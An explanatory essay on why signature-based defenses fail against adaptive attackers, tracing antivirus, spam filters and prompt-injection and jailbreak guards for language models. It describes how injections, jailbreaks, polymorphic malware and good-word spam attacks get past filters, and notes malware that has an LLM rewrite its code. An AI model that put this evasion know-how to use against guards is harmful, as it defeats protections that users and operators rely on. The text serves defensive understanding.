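# Why signature-based defenses fail against adaptive adversaries in machine learning systems

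## What is a signature-based defense, and what is an adaptive adversary?

A signature-based defense recognizes an attack by its similarity to earlier attacks, using stored patterns called signatures or fingerprints. Antivirus programs work this way when they search a file for fragments of known viruses, and so do many of the filters that companies place around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows or probes the defense and changes the attack to get past it. Virus writers did this with polymorphic viruses, whose code changes with each copy. In antivirus software, spam filtering, image recognition and now language models, defenders have had to ask whether a collection of known attacks can keep up with attackers who keep changing them.

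An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. For instance, adding faint noise to a photograph can make a classifier mistake the object in it for a different one. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates early cases to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004, well before anyone tried such attacks on deep neural networks.

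A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whether the attack overrides the developer's wishes or the user's. Some writers, including NIST, also use the term "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker.

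Developers often defend against both by adding a guard, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. NIST considers guards a useful extra layer of defense but warns that attackers can fool them too, and that a guard may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

### From exact copies to trained classifiers

NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a 2007 handbook on software that watches networks for break-ins, defines a signature as "a pattern that corresponds to a known threat." One of its examples is an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, both marks of known malware. If the attacker renames the attachment freepics2.exe, a signature for the old name no longer matches. The guide rates signatures as very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against new threats, disguised threats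 and many variants of known ones. It contrasts them with anomaly-based detection, in which the software builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. This method can catch new attacks but produces many false alarms.

Signatures range from very literal to quite abstract, as an office prank can illustrate. Someone keeps emailing colleagues "Free pizza in the lobby" when there is no pizza, and the mail administrator wants a filter.

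The strictest filter stores a hash, a short code computed from the whole message, and compares it with the hash of each new email. It will practically never block an innocent email, but adding a single full stop to the message is enough to get past it. A filter that stores the string "free pizza" catches more, since it matches any email containing that phrase. A regular expression, which is a pattern with optional and alternative parts, can cover both "free pizzas" and "free hot pizza" in one rule. If the prankster then writes "Complimentary margherita downstairs", none of the three filters matches the email, and the colleagues still go down to the lobby.

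Literal filters like these are currently used against prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot defense whose first layer is a library of "injection signatures", regular expressions and keyword rules that its designers drew from published attacks. Before matching, the software undoes common disguises by converting variant characters to standard ones, collapsing extra spaces and decoding text in encodings such as Base64. It then flags the input, removes the offending segment or blocks the whole message, depending on how confident the match is. Undoing disguises counters the easiest changes an attacker can make, those to spelling and format, but not changes to wording.

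A similarity score is the usual answer to rewording. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If e(x) is the vector of a new text x, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the stored attacks, the score is

s(x) = maxᵢ cos(e(x), e(aᵢ)),

the cosine of the angle between x and the nearest stored attack. It equals 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold. The margherita message now stands a fair chance of being near enough to the original. So does an honest notice that the canteen serves pizza on Fridays, and the lower the administrator sets the threshold, the more honest notices the filter will stop.

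*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) combines both methods. Its detector runs ten regular expressions over each document and computes the document's highest cosine similarity to eight handwritten example sentences. Those eight sentences paraphrase the five injection texts the paper uses as its attack, so testing on those texts mostly measures how well the detector recognizes close variants of its own examples.

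Finally, the administrator could collect a thousand prank emails and a thousand ordinary ones and train a classifier to tell them apart. Training finds whatever features separate the two sets, so nobody writes the pattern by hand.

Most available detectors use these methods. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reviewed open-source detectors for prompt injection and found that every widely used one relied on some mix of handwritten regular expressions, trained classifiers and similarity lookup in a store of past attacks. Munirathinam also tested the regular expressions of one such toolkit, with its other main detectors switched off, on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic benchmarks. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but between 35% and 45% of subtler injections, which lacked the telltale keywords. No attacker had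 reworked any of these prompts to evade the toolkit.

### Does a trained classifier count as a signature?

Including the trained classifier in this family is debatable. The 2007 guide's definition would exclude it, because that definition covers software that compares strings with a list. It is included here because it is trained only on attacks that someone has already collected. It also needs the same upkeep as an antivirus list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes that such detectors cope poorly with unseen threats and require constant retraining. However, a classifier may learn what attacks have in common and then recognize one that resembles no single stored example, though experiments would have to establish whether it does.

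Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found guards that behaved much like keyword lists. They wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words that are common in injection attacks, such as "ignore", and tested existing guards on them. No open-source guard classified more than 60% of the sentences correctly. Since every sentence was harmless, each of these guards had a false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that a defense wrongly flags) of at least 40% on this deliberately difficult set. One guard classified a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack, with nearly all its attention on the word "ignore".

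Li and Liu reduced their own classifier's dependence on keywords by improving its training data. They tested each entry in its vocabulary on its own, noted which words it classified as attacks, and retrained it with harmless sentences containing those words. Its average accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and the difficult sentences was then over 83%, so the dependence came at least partly from the training data.

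More recent evidence partly supports both sides. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Fomin measured their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malicious prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. For other models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

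The classifier's average AUC of 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets shows that it generalizes, since a list of hashes would have scored no better than chance. But at its default threshold, it caught 98.9% of the attacks in one unseen dataset and 42.8% in another. Of the 50 features with the most weight, 28% in one model and 44% in another were shortcuts, meaning that their weight fell by at least half or changed sign when a particular dataset was left out of training. Fomin does not attribute the drop in performance to these shortcuts, because removing them barely changed the score.

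Deployed guards also performed unevenly. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks and 37.3% of the indirect injections while flagging only 0.4% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard, also from Meta, caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, which it was built to detect, but 28.9% of jailbreaks. Fomin states explicitly that none of this tests an adaptive attacker. The prompts were new to the classifiers, but nobody had designed them to evade detection. A trained classifier can recognize more attacks than a fixed string can, but it still depends on the examples it was trained on, so it seems reasonable to count it as a signature-based defense and to expect more of it than of the others.

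### What the attacker knows

A static attack is one that the attacker fixes in advance and does not change in response to the defense. Most benchmarks consist of static attacks, because a fixed list is easy to reuse. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless one knows what counts as an attempt, which could be a single email or a target that the attacker may try a thousand times.

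An adaptive attacker sends a variant, checks the result, keeps whatever came closest to working and tries again. People can do this by hand or automate it with a program or another language model. Doing it with permission, to find weaknesses before someone else does, is called red-teaming. Nasr and colleagues used this method to get past twelve published language-model defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

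How fast the attacker learns depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate which change to the input will change the output most. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Some systems include a numerical score with each answer, while others return only the verdict. For the prankster, white-box access means having a printout of the filter's rules. If the filter returned "87% likely to be a prank", the prankster could try different words and see which ones lowered the score. A filter that only delivers or rejects each email reveals much less per email, but it still reveals some information. NIST describes the white-box case as a test against the worst possible adversary and the black-box case as the most practical for real attackers, with "gray-box" cases in between.

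Machine learning defenses should be tested as if the attacker knows their design. Cryptographers adopted this principle in the nineteenth century. In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant keeping the tables, codebooks and devices secret, which was difficult because many people had to carry them and any engagement might expose them. The key still had to stay secret, but the correspondents could memorize it and change it at will.

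Signatures fit badly into this scheme because a list of signatures is part of the apparatus and contains no key. Anyone who has read the list knows what to avoid. The nearest thing to a key is information specific to one installation. Munirathinam assumes an attacker who has the detector's source code, thresholds and published test results, but not the installation's history of past attacks or the decoy tokens its operator has planted.

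Hiding the rules helps the defender, because an attacker who must discover them by trial spends time and may be noticed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this aside and ask whether someone with ample computing power can break a defense at all. They point out that a few days of work on rented processors is a much smaller obstacle than the effort needed to break a modern cipher. The number of tries and the price still matter a good deal to a company that wants to know how hard an attack would be for a casual intruder.

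### What the attacker cannot change

The prankster can change the email's wording, spelling, length, language and sender name, and the prank will still work. But the prank needs a false promise good enough to get people to the lobby. A property that an attack needs in order to work is called an invariant. A filter that called reception to ask about the pizza would be checking an invariant. A useful question about any defense is whether it matches an invariant or something the attacker can change freely.

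*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies this distinction to malicious PDF files. An attacker can add any amount of inert material to such a file and it will still work, but removing one script tag may disarm it. Tong and colleagues looked for "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. They then retrained detectors against a simulated attacker who could alter all the other features. For detectors that judge a PDF by its internal structure, this improved resistance to real evasion attacks from poor to good.

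Standard statistical methods did not identify the conserved features. A feature can predict past attacks very well and still be one the attacker can drop, such as the word "ignore", and a classifier trained on past attacks cannot distinguish such features from conserved ones. Tong and colleagues also compared two ways of hardening a detector. The detector they retrained on the output of one attack program remained vulnerable to other attacks. The one they trained against the simulated attacker, with the conserved features held fixed, resisted a series of attacks, including some that altered the conserved features. This result is encouraging for learned defenses, but it also means that an invariant is reliable only to the extent that the defender knows what attackers can do.

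The invariant in a malicious PDF is a piece of code that has to run, but a harmful request to a chatbot may have no invariant except its meaning. NIST cites an attack in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that refuses the plain word supplies the harmful information. The two requests may have no telltale string in common, so a filter would have to recognize their shared meaning in whatever form it appears.

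## How did virus writers get past antivirus signatures?

A computer virus spreads by attaching copies of itself to other programs. The first viruses that infected files made identical copies, so antivirus researchers could find them easily. For each new virus, a researcher picked a sequence of machine instructions that appeared in every copy and seemingly in no other program. The antivirus program then searched every executable file for these sequences. In *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, Nachenberg (1997), then an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, calls these early products "glorified string-searching programs". The paper describes how virus writers and antivirus companies kept responding to each other after that.

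At first, the main problem was speed, because searching hundreds of kilobytes of code for hundreds of signatures took a long time on the computers of the day. But nearly all viruses took control at the host program's entry point, where execution begins, because a virus there is certain to run. Scanners could therefore start at the entry point, follow any jump to its destination and search only the code they found there.

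### Encrypted and polymorphic viruses

Virus writers responded by encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus consists of a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that unscrambles it when the infected program runs. Most of these viruses used a new key for each infection, so the body's bytes differed from copy to copy, and a signature taken from one body would not match the next. The writer could not scramble the decryption routine too, because the processor has to execute it directly. The routine was the same in every copy, so researchers began taking their signatures from it.

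These signatures had to be short because the routines were small, often only 10 to 15 distinct bytes or a little more. A short signature is more likely to appear in an innocent program. If the bytes in a file were random, a particular sequence of k bytes would start at any given position with probability 1/256ᵏ, since a byte has 256 possible values. For three bytes, this is about one in 16.8 million, so a scanner would find about 30 false matches on average in 500 megabytes of clean files. For ten bytes, it would find practically none.

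Real programs are far from random, however, and even the longer signatures caused false alarms. *Metamorphic Virus* (Konstantinou, 2008) points out that some harmless programs, such as wrappers that protect software against debugging, may use a decryption routine similar to a virus's. Different viruses could also share a routine, so the scanner might report the wrong virus.

Scanners reduced these errors by trying to break the encryption. In Nachenberg's example, a virus shifts every letter by a fixed number, so VIRUS becomes WJSVT in one copy and XKTWU in another. A scanner searching for VIRUS can work out the shift from the first letter and check whether the other four letters are shifted by the same amount. Researchers called this x-raying, and it often worked because most virus writers used simple ciphers.

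The decryption routine was now the only visible part that stayed constant, and polymorphic viruses changed that too. A polymorphic virus carries a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each infection. All the routines do the same job, but they use different instructions, often mixed with instructions that do nothing. According to Konstantinou, the first known polymorphic virus, 1260, had no sequence longer than three bytes common to all its copies. As the calculation above shows, three bytes are too few to search for.

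In 1991, a Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, which less experienced writers could attach to their own viruses. Its decryption routines had only one byte in common, and even that byte changed position. To detect viruses like these, researchers had to write special programs that looked for code typical of a particular engine. Each program took a trained researcher a lot of work, many slowed the scanner down, and they tended to mistake legitimate programs for viruses.

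They also missed infections. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie recall tests in which most scanners failed to detect some of the files infected with MtE viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. If the user restored the detected files from clean backups, the missed copies stayed on the machine and went on infecting files. After enough rounds of detection and restoration, every program on the machine could be infected without the scanner detecting any of them.

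### Generic decryption

Around 1995, several antivirus companies began letting suspect programs run their own decryption routines. This method, called generic decryption, works because an encrypted virus has to decrypt itself before it can do anything.

The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated computer where the program cannot harm the real one, and starts executing it at the entry point. If the file is infected, the first instructions either belong to the decryption routine or lead to it, and the routine restores the virus body in the emulator's memory. At regular intervals, the scanner looks for signatures of known viruses in the parts of memory that the program has changed. If it finds one, it reports the infection and can name the exact strain. If it finds nothing for long enough, a control module stops the emulation and the scanner moves to the next file.

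The signatures were the same kind that the first antivirus programs used. They worked again because the scanner now compared them with the decrypted body, which was the same in every infection however elaborate the encryption. Researchers also had the whole body to choose from, so they could use longer signatures, which made false alarms much rarer.

Nachenberg reports that generic decryption also let researchers add detection for a new virus within minutes or hours, even though virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate mutation engine.

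The main drawback of emulation was scanning time. Emulating every program for five minutes would have caught almost all polymorphic viruses, but few users would have put up with such a slow scanner. Stopping after 15 instructions would have been fast, but a virus could evade detection by starting with a few instructions that did nothing. Since most files are clean, the scanner also spent most of its time emulating programs that never decrypted a virus.

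No rule for when to stop is perfect. Nachenberg compares the problem to determining whether a program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no program can always do. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without error. Each antivirus company settled on its own compromise.

Some polymorphic viruses could escape generic decryption, and Nachenberg warned that they might be no harder to write than the others. For example, a virus could use instructions specific to an older processor, the 80286, which an emulator of the newer 80486 might not execute properly. Such a virus would not run on a real 80486 either, but many people still had older machines. Emulating every file on some 20 types of processor would have made the scanner too slow to use. Konstantinou describes malware that uses a more direct method. It checks whether it is running in an emulator and,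 if so, behaves differently or does not run.

### Viruses without a constant body

Generic decryption depended on an encrypted virus decrypting itself and on the decrypted body being the same in every copy. Only the decryption was unavoidable, since a virus can work just as well with a different body in each copy, as long as each body does the same job. Virus writers had kept the body constant because encrypting it was much easier than rewriting it.

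A metamorphic virus rewrites its own body, though some early ones did so in fairly simple ways. Regswap, from December 1998, used the same instructions in every generation but changed which of the processor's registers (small internal storage slots) they worked on. A signature with wildcards in the right places could still match it. Ghost, discovered in 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible arrangements. A scanner could still find it with search strings, because the subroutines themselves did not change. The number of variants is therefore a poor measure of how hard a virus is to detect, since one good signature can cover millions of variants if they all share a long enough piece of code.

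The Zperm viruses, also from 2000, inserted and removed jumps and useless instructions in their own code, and sometimes replaced an instruction with an equivalent one. Unlike a polymorphic virus, they never restored a constant body, even in memory. Ször and Ferrie conclude that no search string could detect them, whether the scanner looked in the file or in an emulator's memory.

Researchers had to look for other traces. A virus called Zmist took a host program apart, inserted itself among the pieces and put the program back together. When it used encryption, it enlarged the host's data section by at least 32 kilobytes in memory but left the section's size on disk unchanged. A scanner could check for this mismatch, but the check also flagged some harmless compressed programs.

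A better method was to watch what the virus did. Viruses in one class of the ACG family, for instance, always had the same values in certain registers when they called the operating system. A scanner could run the program in an emulator, stop it at those calls and compare the values. This is still a signature, but it describes the program's behavior and can match even when the code looks different. Support for this kind of detection was uneven, and Ször and Ferrie report that most antivirus products still missed ACG from time to time, although it appeared regularly in a well-known series of tests.

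Virus writers also made emulation slower and less reliable. The Bistro virus could start with useless code that ran for millions of steps before anything else happened. Other viruses spread only on certain days or with an active internet connection, so a scanner might emulate them and see nothing suspicious. By the time of Ször and Ferrie's paper, adding detection for a single virus that existed only in researchers' collections could easily slow scanning by 5% to 15%.

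Metamorphism was difficult for virus writers too. Zmist hid its starting point so well that the host program sometimes never reached it, and the virus did not run. Konstantinou wrote in 2008 that no real metamorphic virus had appeared in the wild since Simile in 2002, and attributed their rarity to the difficulty of writing a decent metamorphic engine. So although metamorphic viruses could defeat string signatures completely, few attackers had the skill to write one.

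### Storm, and signatures written by machine

Attackers could produce variety more easily by keeping the mutation engine on their own server and sending out only the finished variants. This also hid the engine from researchers. A polymorphic virus normally carries its engine with it, so a researcher who has one copy can study how the virus makes others.

The distributors of the 2007 Storm worm evaded signatures by replacing its variants quickly. Computerwoche's *RSA* quotes a speaker at the RSA security conference who said that the worm had more than 40,000 distinct variants, released in short bursts. A variant had often stopped circulating by the time an antivirus company released a signature for it. In the same article, Eugene Kaspersky, the founder of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes malicious websites whose malware could change with every download. An attacker who replaces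 variants this quickly does not need any of them to be especially hard to recognize, because each one only has to work until its signature is released.

An obvious response was to have a program write the signatures. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song built such a system in *Polygraph* (2005) for worms, which spread across networks without attaching themselves to other programs. It compared suspicious network traffic with harmless traffic and looked for short strings that the worm's copies shared. One string might be too short to make a good signature, but harmless traffic seldom contained all of them.

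Newsome, Karp and Song argued that even a polymorphic worm has to keep some strings unchanged, because its attack works only if it follows the network protocol and supplies certain memory addresses. In their tests, signatures built from those strings missed few worms and caused few false alarms.

A year later, the same three researchers showed in *Paragraph* how a worm's author could mislead the system. The author controls the copies that the system learns from, so he or she can put extra strings in all the early ones. The system may then include these strings in the signature because every copy it has seen contains them. When the author later leaves one out, a signature that requires all of them no longer matches, and the system has to start learning again. The author doesn't need to tamper with the system or mislabel any traffic. Tong and colleagues' detectors for malicious PDFs had a similar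 problem, since past attacks alone do not show which features an attacker can drop.

### Malware detection in 2025 and 2026

Antivirus companies now face far more samples than people could examine by hand. The independent testing institute AV-TEST reports in *Malware* that over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs appear each day, or about five a second. This figure is best treated as rough, because AV-TEST was already reporting it in April 2022.

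Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) counts fewer. It recorded an average of 309,000 new malware variants a day between mid-2023 and mid-2024, up 26% on the year before, according to silicon.eu's *BSI Report*. For the following year, mgm's *BSI IT Status Report 2025* gives the BSI's figure as 280,000. So the spread of AI coding tools had not produced a steady rise in this count, at least up to mid-2025.

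Signatures are now one of several layers of detection. The security company Palo Alto Networks, for example, sells a product that blocks known malware and uses behavioral analysis and machine learning against unknown programs. The company's report *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes how these layers dealt with a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organizations.

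The application's installer carried a code-signing certificate, which made it look legitimate and at first kept static detection (analysis of the file without running it) from flagging it. Behavioral analysis then found that hardly any other software in the organization came from the same signer, and that the file's contents looked almost random, which suggests packed or encrypted code. The company then ran the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment much like the emulators of the 1990s, and the result caused the file to be blocked.

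Palo Alto Networks also published the hashes of this file and eleven others, which let everyone else block exact copies at almost no cost.

Attackers still consider signatures worth evading. In June 2025, Google's threat researchers identified PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that requests new code from Google's language model Gemini to help it avoid antivirus software. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the developer's goal as a metamorphic script. Having to write a metamorphic engine had held most virus writers back, and PROMPTFLUX's developer was trying to leave that work to a language model.

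PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that replaced the old code with the new, and Google found that the malware could not yet compromise a victim's device or network. Parts of it also stayed constant. In the version that rewrote itself hourly, each new copy had to keep the instructions for contacting Gemini and the access key. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's researchers found PROMPTFLUX by searching uploads to VirusTotal, a popular malware-scanning service, for code that contacted Gemini. The author had been uploading new versions there, probably to see whether scanners would detect them.

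Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists four malware families whose developers used AI to disguise code, and calls such efforts "often experimental". But attackers linked to Russia had already used two of them, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain harmless filler code, probably written by a language model. LONGSTREAM has 32 separate pieces of code that check the computer's daylight saving setting. This filler works much like the do-nothing instructions of the 1990s, except that it looks like ordinary administrative work.

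Reports of AI malware can also exaggerate the threat. PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware program on Google's 2025 list, was a proof of concept by New York University researchers that the security firm ESET at first mistook for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

Palo Alto Networks tried to measure how much of this malware reaches real targets. It collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, including a few that merely had "ChatGPT" in the filename, and searched for them in records from its customers' computers from December 2024 to June 2025. It found only 12, and its products detected all of them with the methods they use for any other malware. The company concludes that AI changes how attackers write malware but not how it behaves when it runs.

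This is good news for behavioral detection, but the study could easily have missed malware that rewrites itself. The company identified its samples by their hashes, which change each time a program rewrites itself. Its records also end in the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX. By November 2026, Google was reporting that attackers increasingly use autonomous systems of several AI agents.

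## Have spam filters kept up with spammers, and how?

Spammers send the same advertisement to millions of people, so anyone who recognizes one copy can help block the rest. By 2001, two systems let mail servers share fingerprints of spam.

In *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005), Prakash explains how Vipul's Razor, a spam filter he wrote, worked. When a user reported a message as spam, Razor reduced it to a set of fingerprints and sent them to central servers, where other users' software could look them up. Spammers could send in reports too, so Razor kept a trust score for each reporter, which rose when they agreed with already trusted users and fell when they disagreed. Prakash put the accuracy of the free version at about 90%.

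The other system, the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC), counts copies. A mail server submits checksums of each message it receives, and DCC returns the number of recipients reported so far. A high count shows only that a message is bulk mail, so users have to list the newsletters they want to keep receiving.

Spammers responded by adding random text to each copy, which gave every copy a different hash. DCC therefore uses "fuzzy" checksums that ignore parts of the message. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, the company has had to modify the checksums several times since late 2000 as spam changed.

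In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham predicted that if checksums became a serious obstacle, spammers would generate each message from a template with interchangeable words. In another essay, he wrote that spammers had always had the upper hand against signature-based filters, because whenever developers learned to ignore one kind of random insertion, spammers switched to another.

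Fingerprints remained in use, but some filters gave them little weight. Sarafijanovic and Le Boudec (2007) report that the filter at their university, EPFL, gave a Razor match about as much weight as a subject line in capital letters, and much less than its statistical score. They suspected that this was to protect good mail, since the fingerprints were too imprecise to separate it reliably from spam.

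### Filters that score words

Graham had first spent about six months writing rules for individual features of spam. One rule, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more good mail.

Graham then tried counting words in about 4,000 spams and 4,000 good emails. If a word occurs b times in N_b spams and g times in N_g good emails, the filter gives it the spam probability

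p = (b/N_b) / (b/N_b + 2g/N_g).

The factor of 2 makes the filter a little more reluctant to block good mail. For each new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)).

Graham's filter blocks a message if the estimated probability that it is spam is above 0.9. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no good mail. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports that a statistical filter from 1998 caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives.

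Graham wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared in many of Graham's emails and in none of the spam, so it worked rather like a password. A spammer with a copy of the software would still not know which words worked for which person. These personal word counts are probably the closest spam filters came to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's scheme.

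Graham expected that spammers would have to make their messages look like each recipient's ordinary mail, which would leave little room for a sales pitch. But one spam had already got through because it happened to contain words common in his own mail, such as "perl" and "python", and a spammer could add such words deliberately.

Taking the logarithm of the odds lets a filter add scores instead of multiplying probabilities. Each word gets a positive score if it suggests spam and a negative one if it suggests good mail. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores 3 or more, and an advertisement for watches scores 6. If the spammer adds seven innocent words, such as "meeting" and "Thursday", at −0.5 each, the score falls to 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 and the filter delivers the message with the advertisement intact.

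The administrator could lower the threshold to 2. This would stop the message, but it would also stop every legitimate email that scores between 2 and 3, and the spammer could get through again by adding two more words.

Retraining works better. Once users have reported the padded message, the seven words have appeared in spam, so their scores rise. If they rise to zero, the advertisement scores +6 again and the filter blocks it. But those words also lowered the scores of honest mail. Suppose a genuine invoice scores +4 for its language about payment and −2.5 for five of the seven words. It used to get through with a total of 1.5, but now it scores 4 and is blocked. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) describes an experiment with a similar effect, in which a poisoned filter became more likely to classify messages as spam and its false positive rate rose.

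### How many innocent words does a spammer need?

Lowd and Meek measured this on real mail in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled and tested them on 10,000 later ones. One filter used naive Bayes, which scores each word separately, much as Graham's did. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts all the scores together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, though some of the apparent false positives were users' labeling mistakes.

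They then measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to both filters, probably because many spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or other public texts but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them without sending any test messages.

A spammer with an account behind the filter could do better still. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one message that the filter delivers and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second word by word until the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this barely blocked message one at a time, and any word that gets it delivered is a good one. A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words. Both versions need only black-box access.

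| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found by testing | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262 test messages) |
| Strongest words found by testing | 29 words (61,982 test messages) | 9 words (68,987 test messages) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was much easier to defeat by testing. It gave some words very large negative scores, so a spammer who found them needed to add only a few to a message. A filter's accuracy on ordinary spam was therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist an adaptive spammer.

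The filters were also more vulnerable when they blocked less good mail, which Lowd and Meek tested briefly with a false positive rate of 5%. Whether an attack is practical also depends on how many test messages it needs. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

Frequent retraining was the only defense Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, a spammer added up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 good words to each spam message, which reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 99.9%. After retraining on examples of the padded messages, both filters they tested blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer kept using the same list. They "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

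### Predicting the spammer's next change

Retraining only helps after the spammer has acted. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build a filter that could predict the spammer's changes. They treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides lose points for some actions. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses 1 point for each added word, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss. The spammer knows the filter's scores and makes the changes that get the message delivered with the fewest points lost.

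The new filter reverses this calculation. For each message that looks innocent, it works out which spams a spammer could have turned into this message with the fewest changes needed to get through, and includes how common those spams are in its estimate of how likely the message is to be spam. The padded watch advertisement would look suspicious because it has exactly as many innocent words as it needs. Removing any one of the seven would bring its score back to 3, and the filter would block it. An honest email that scores −4 is less suspicious, since no spammer would add so many unnecessary words.

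Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 good emails and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the original spams and all 481 after the simulated spammer added words. The new filter missed 93 of the altered spams. It blocked no good emails, while the ordinary filter blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

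These results depend on the strong assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer thinks the filter is an ordinary one. A spammer who knew about the new filter could add two extra innocent words to the watch advertisement so that it no longer looked like the lowest-cost disguise. Lowd and Meek also considered these assumptions unrealistic.

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated repeated rounds, and the two sides never settled on fixed strategies. When the spammer used certain words heavily, the filter stopped scoring them as innocent, so the spammer dropped them. The filter then scored them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. Even so, the new filter, which predicted the spammer's changes, did better than the ordinary one in every round.

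### Poisoning the training data

Spammers can also exploit retraining, much as worm authors could mislead Polygraph. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter, by sending it spam that contained an entire dictionary. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, but also came to associate ordinary words with spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified so much good mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. The messages were so long that they made up far more than 1% of the training text.

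An attacker can also target individual emails, as a company might do to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably include. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targeted emails. One defense measured how each new message affected the filter's accuracy and rejected harmful ones. In a small test, it caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It did not catch the targeted attack, because that attack harms an email that has not arrived yet.

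### Checking the sender

The same newsletter can be spam to one person and welcome to another, so a filter that reads only the text cannot always tell which it is. No wording is common to all spam, but most spammers have to send a lot of mail that people do not want. Graham estimated that at best 15 people in a million replied to a spam, so a spammer needs an enormous number of recipients to make money. If mail providers can tell which messages come from the same sender, they can count that sender's messages and the complaints about them, however the spammer words the text.

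Email originally made this difficult because anyone could write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now help mail servers check it:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of servers that may send its mail.
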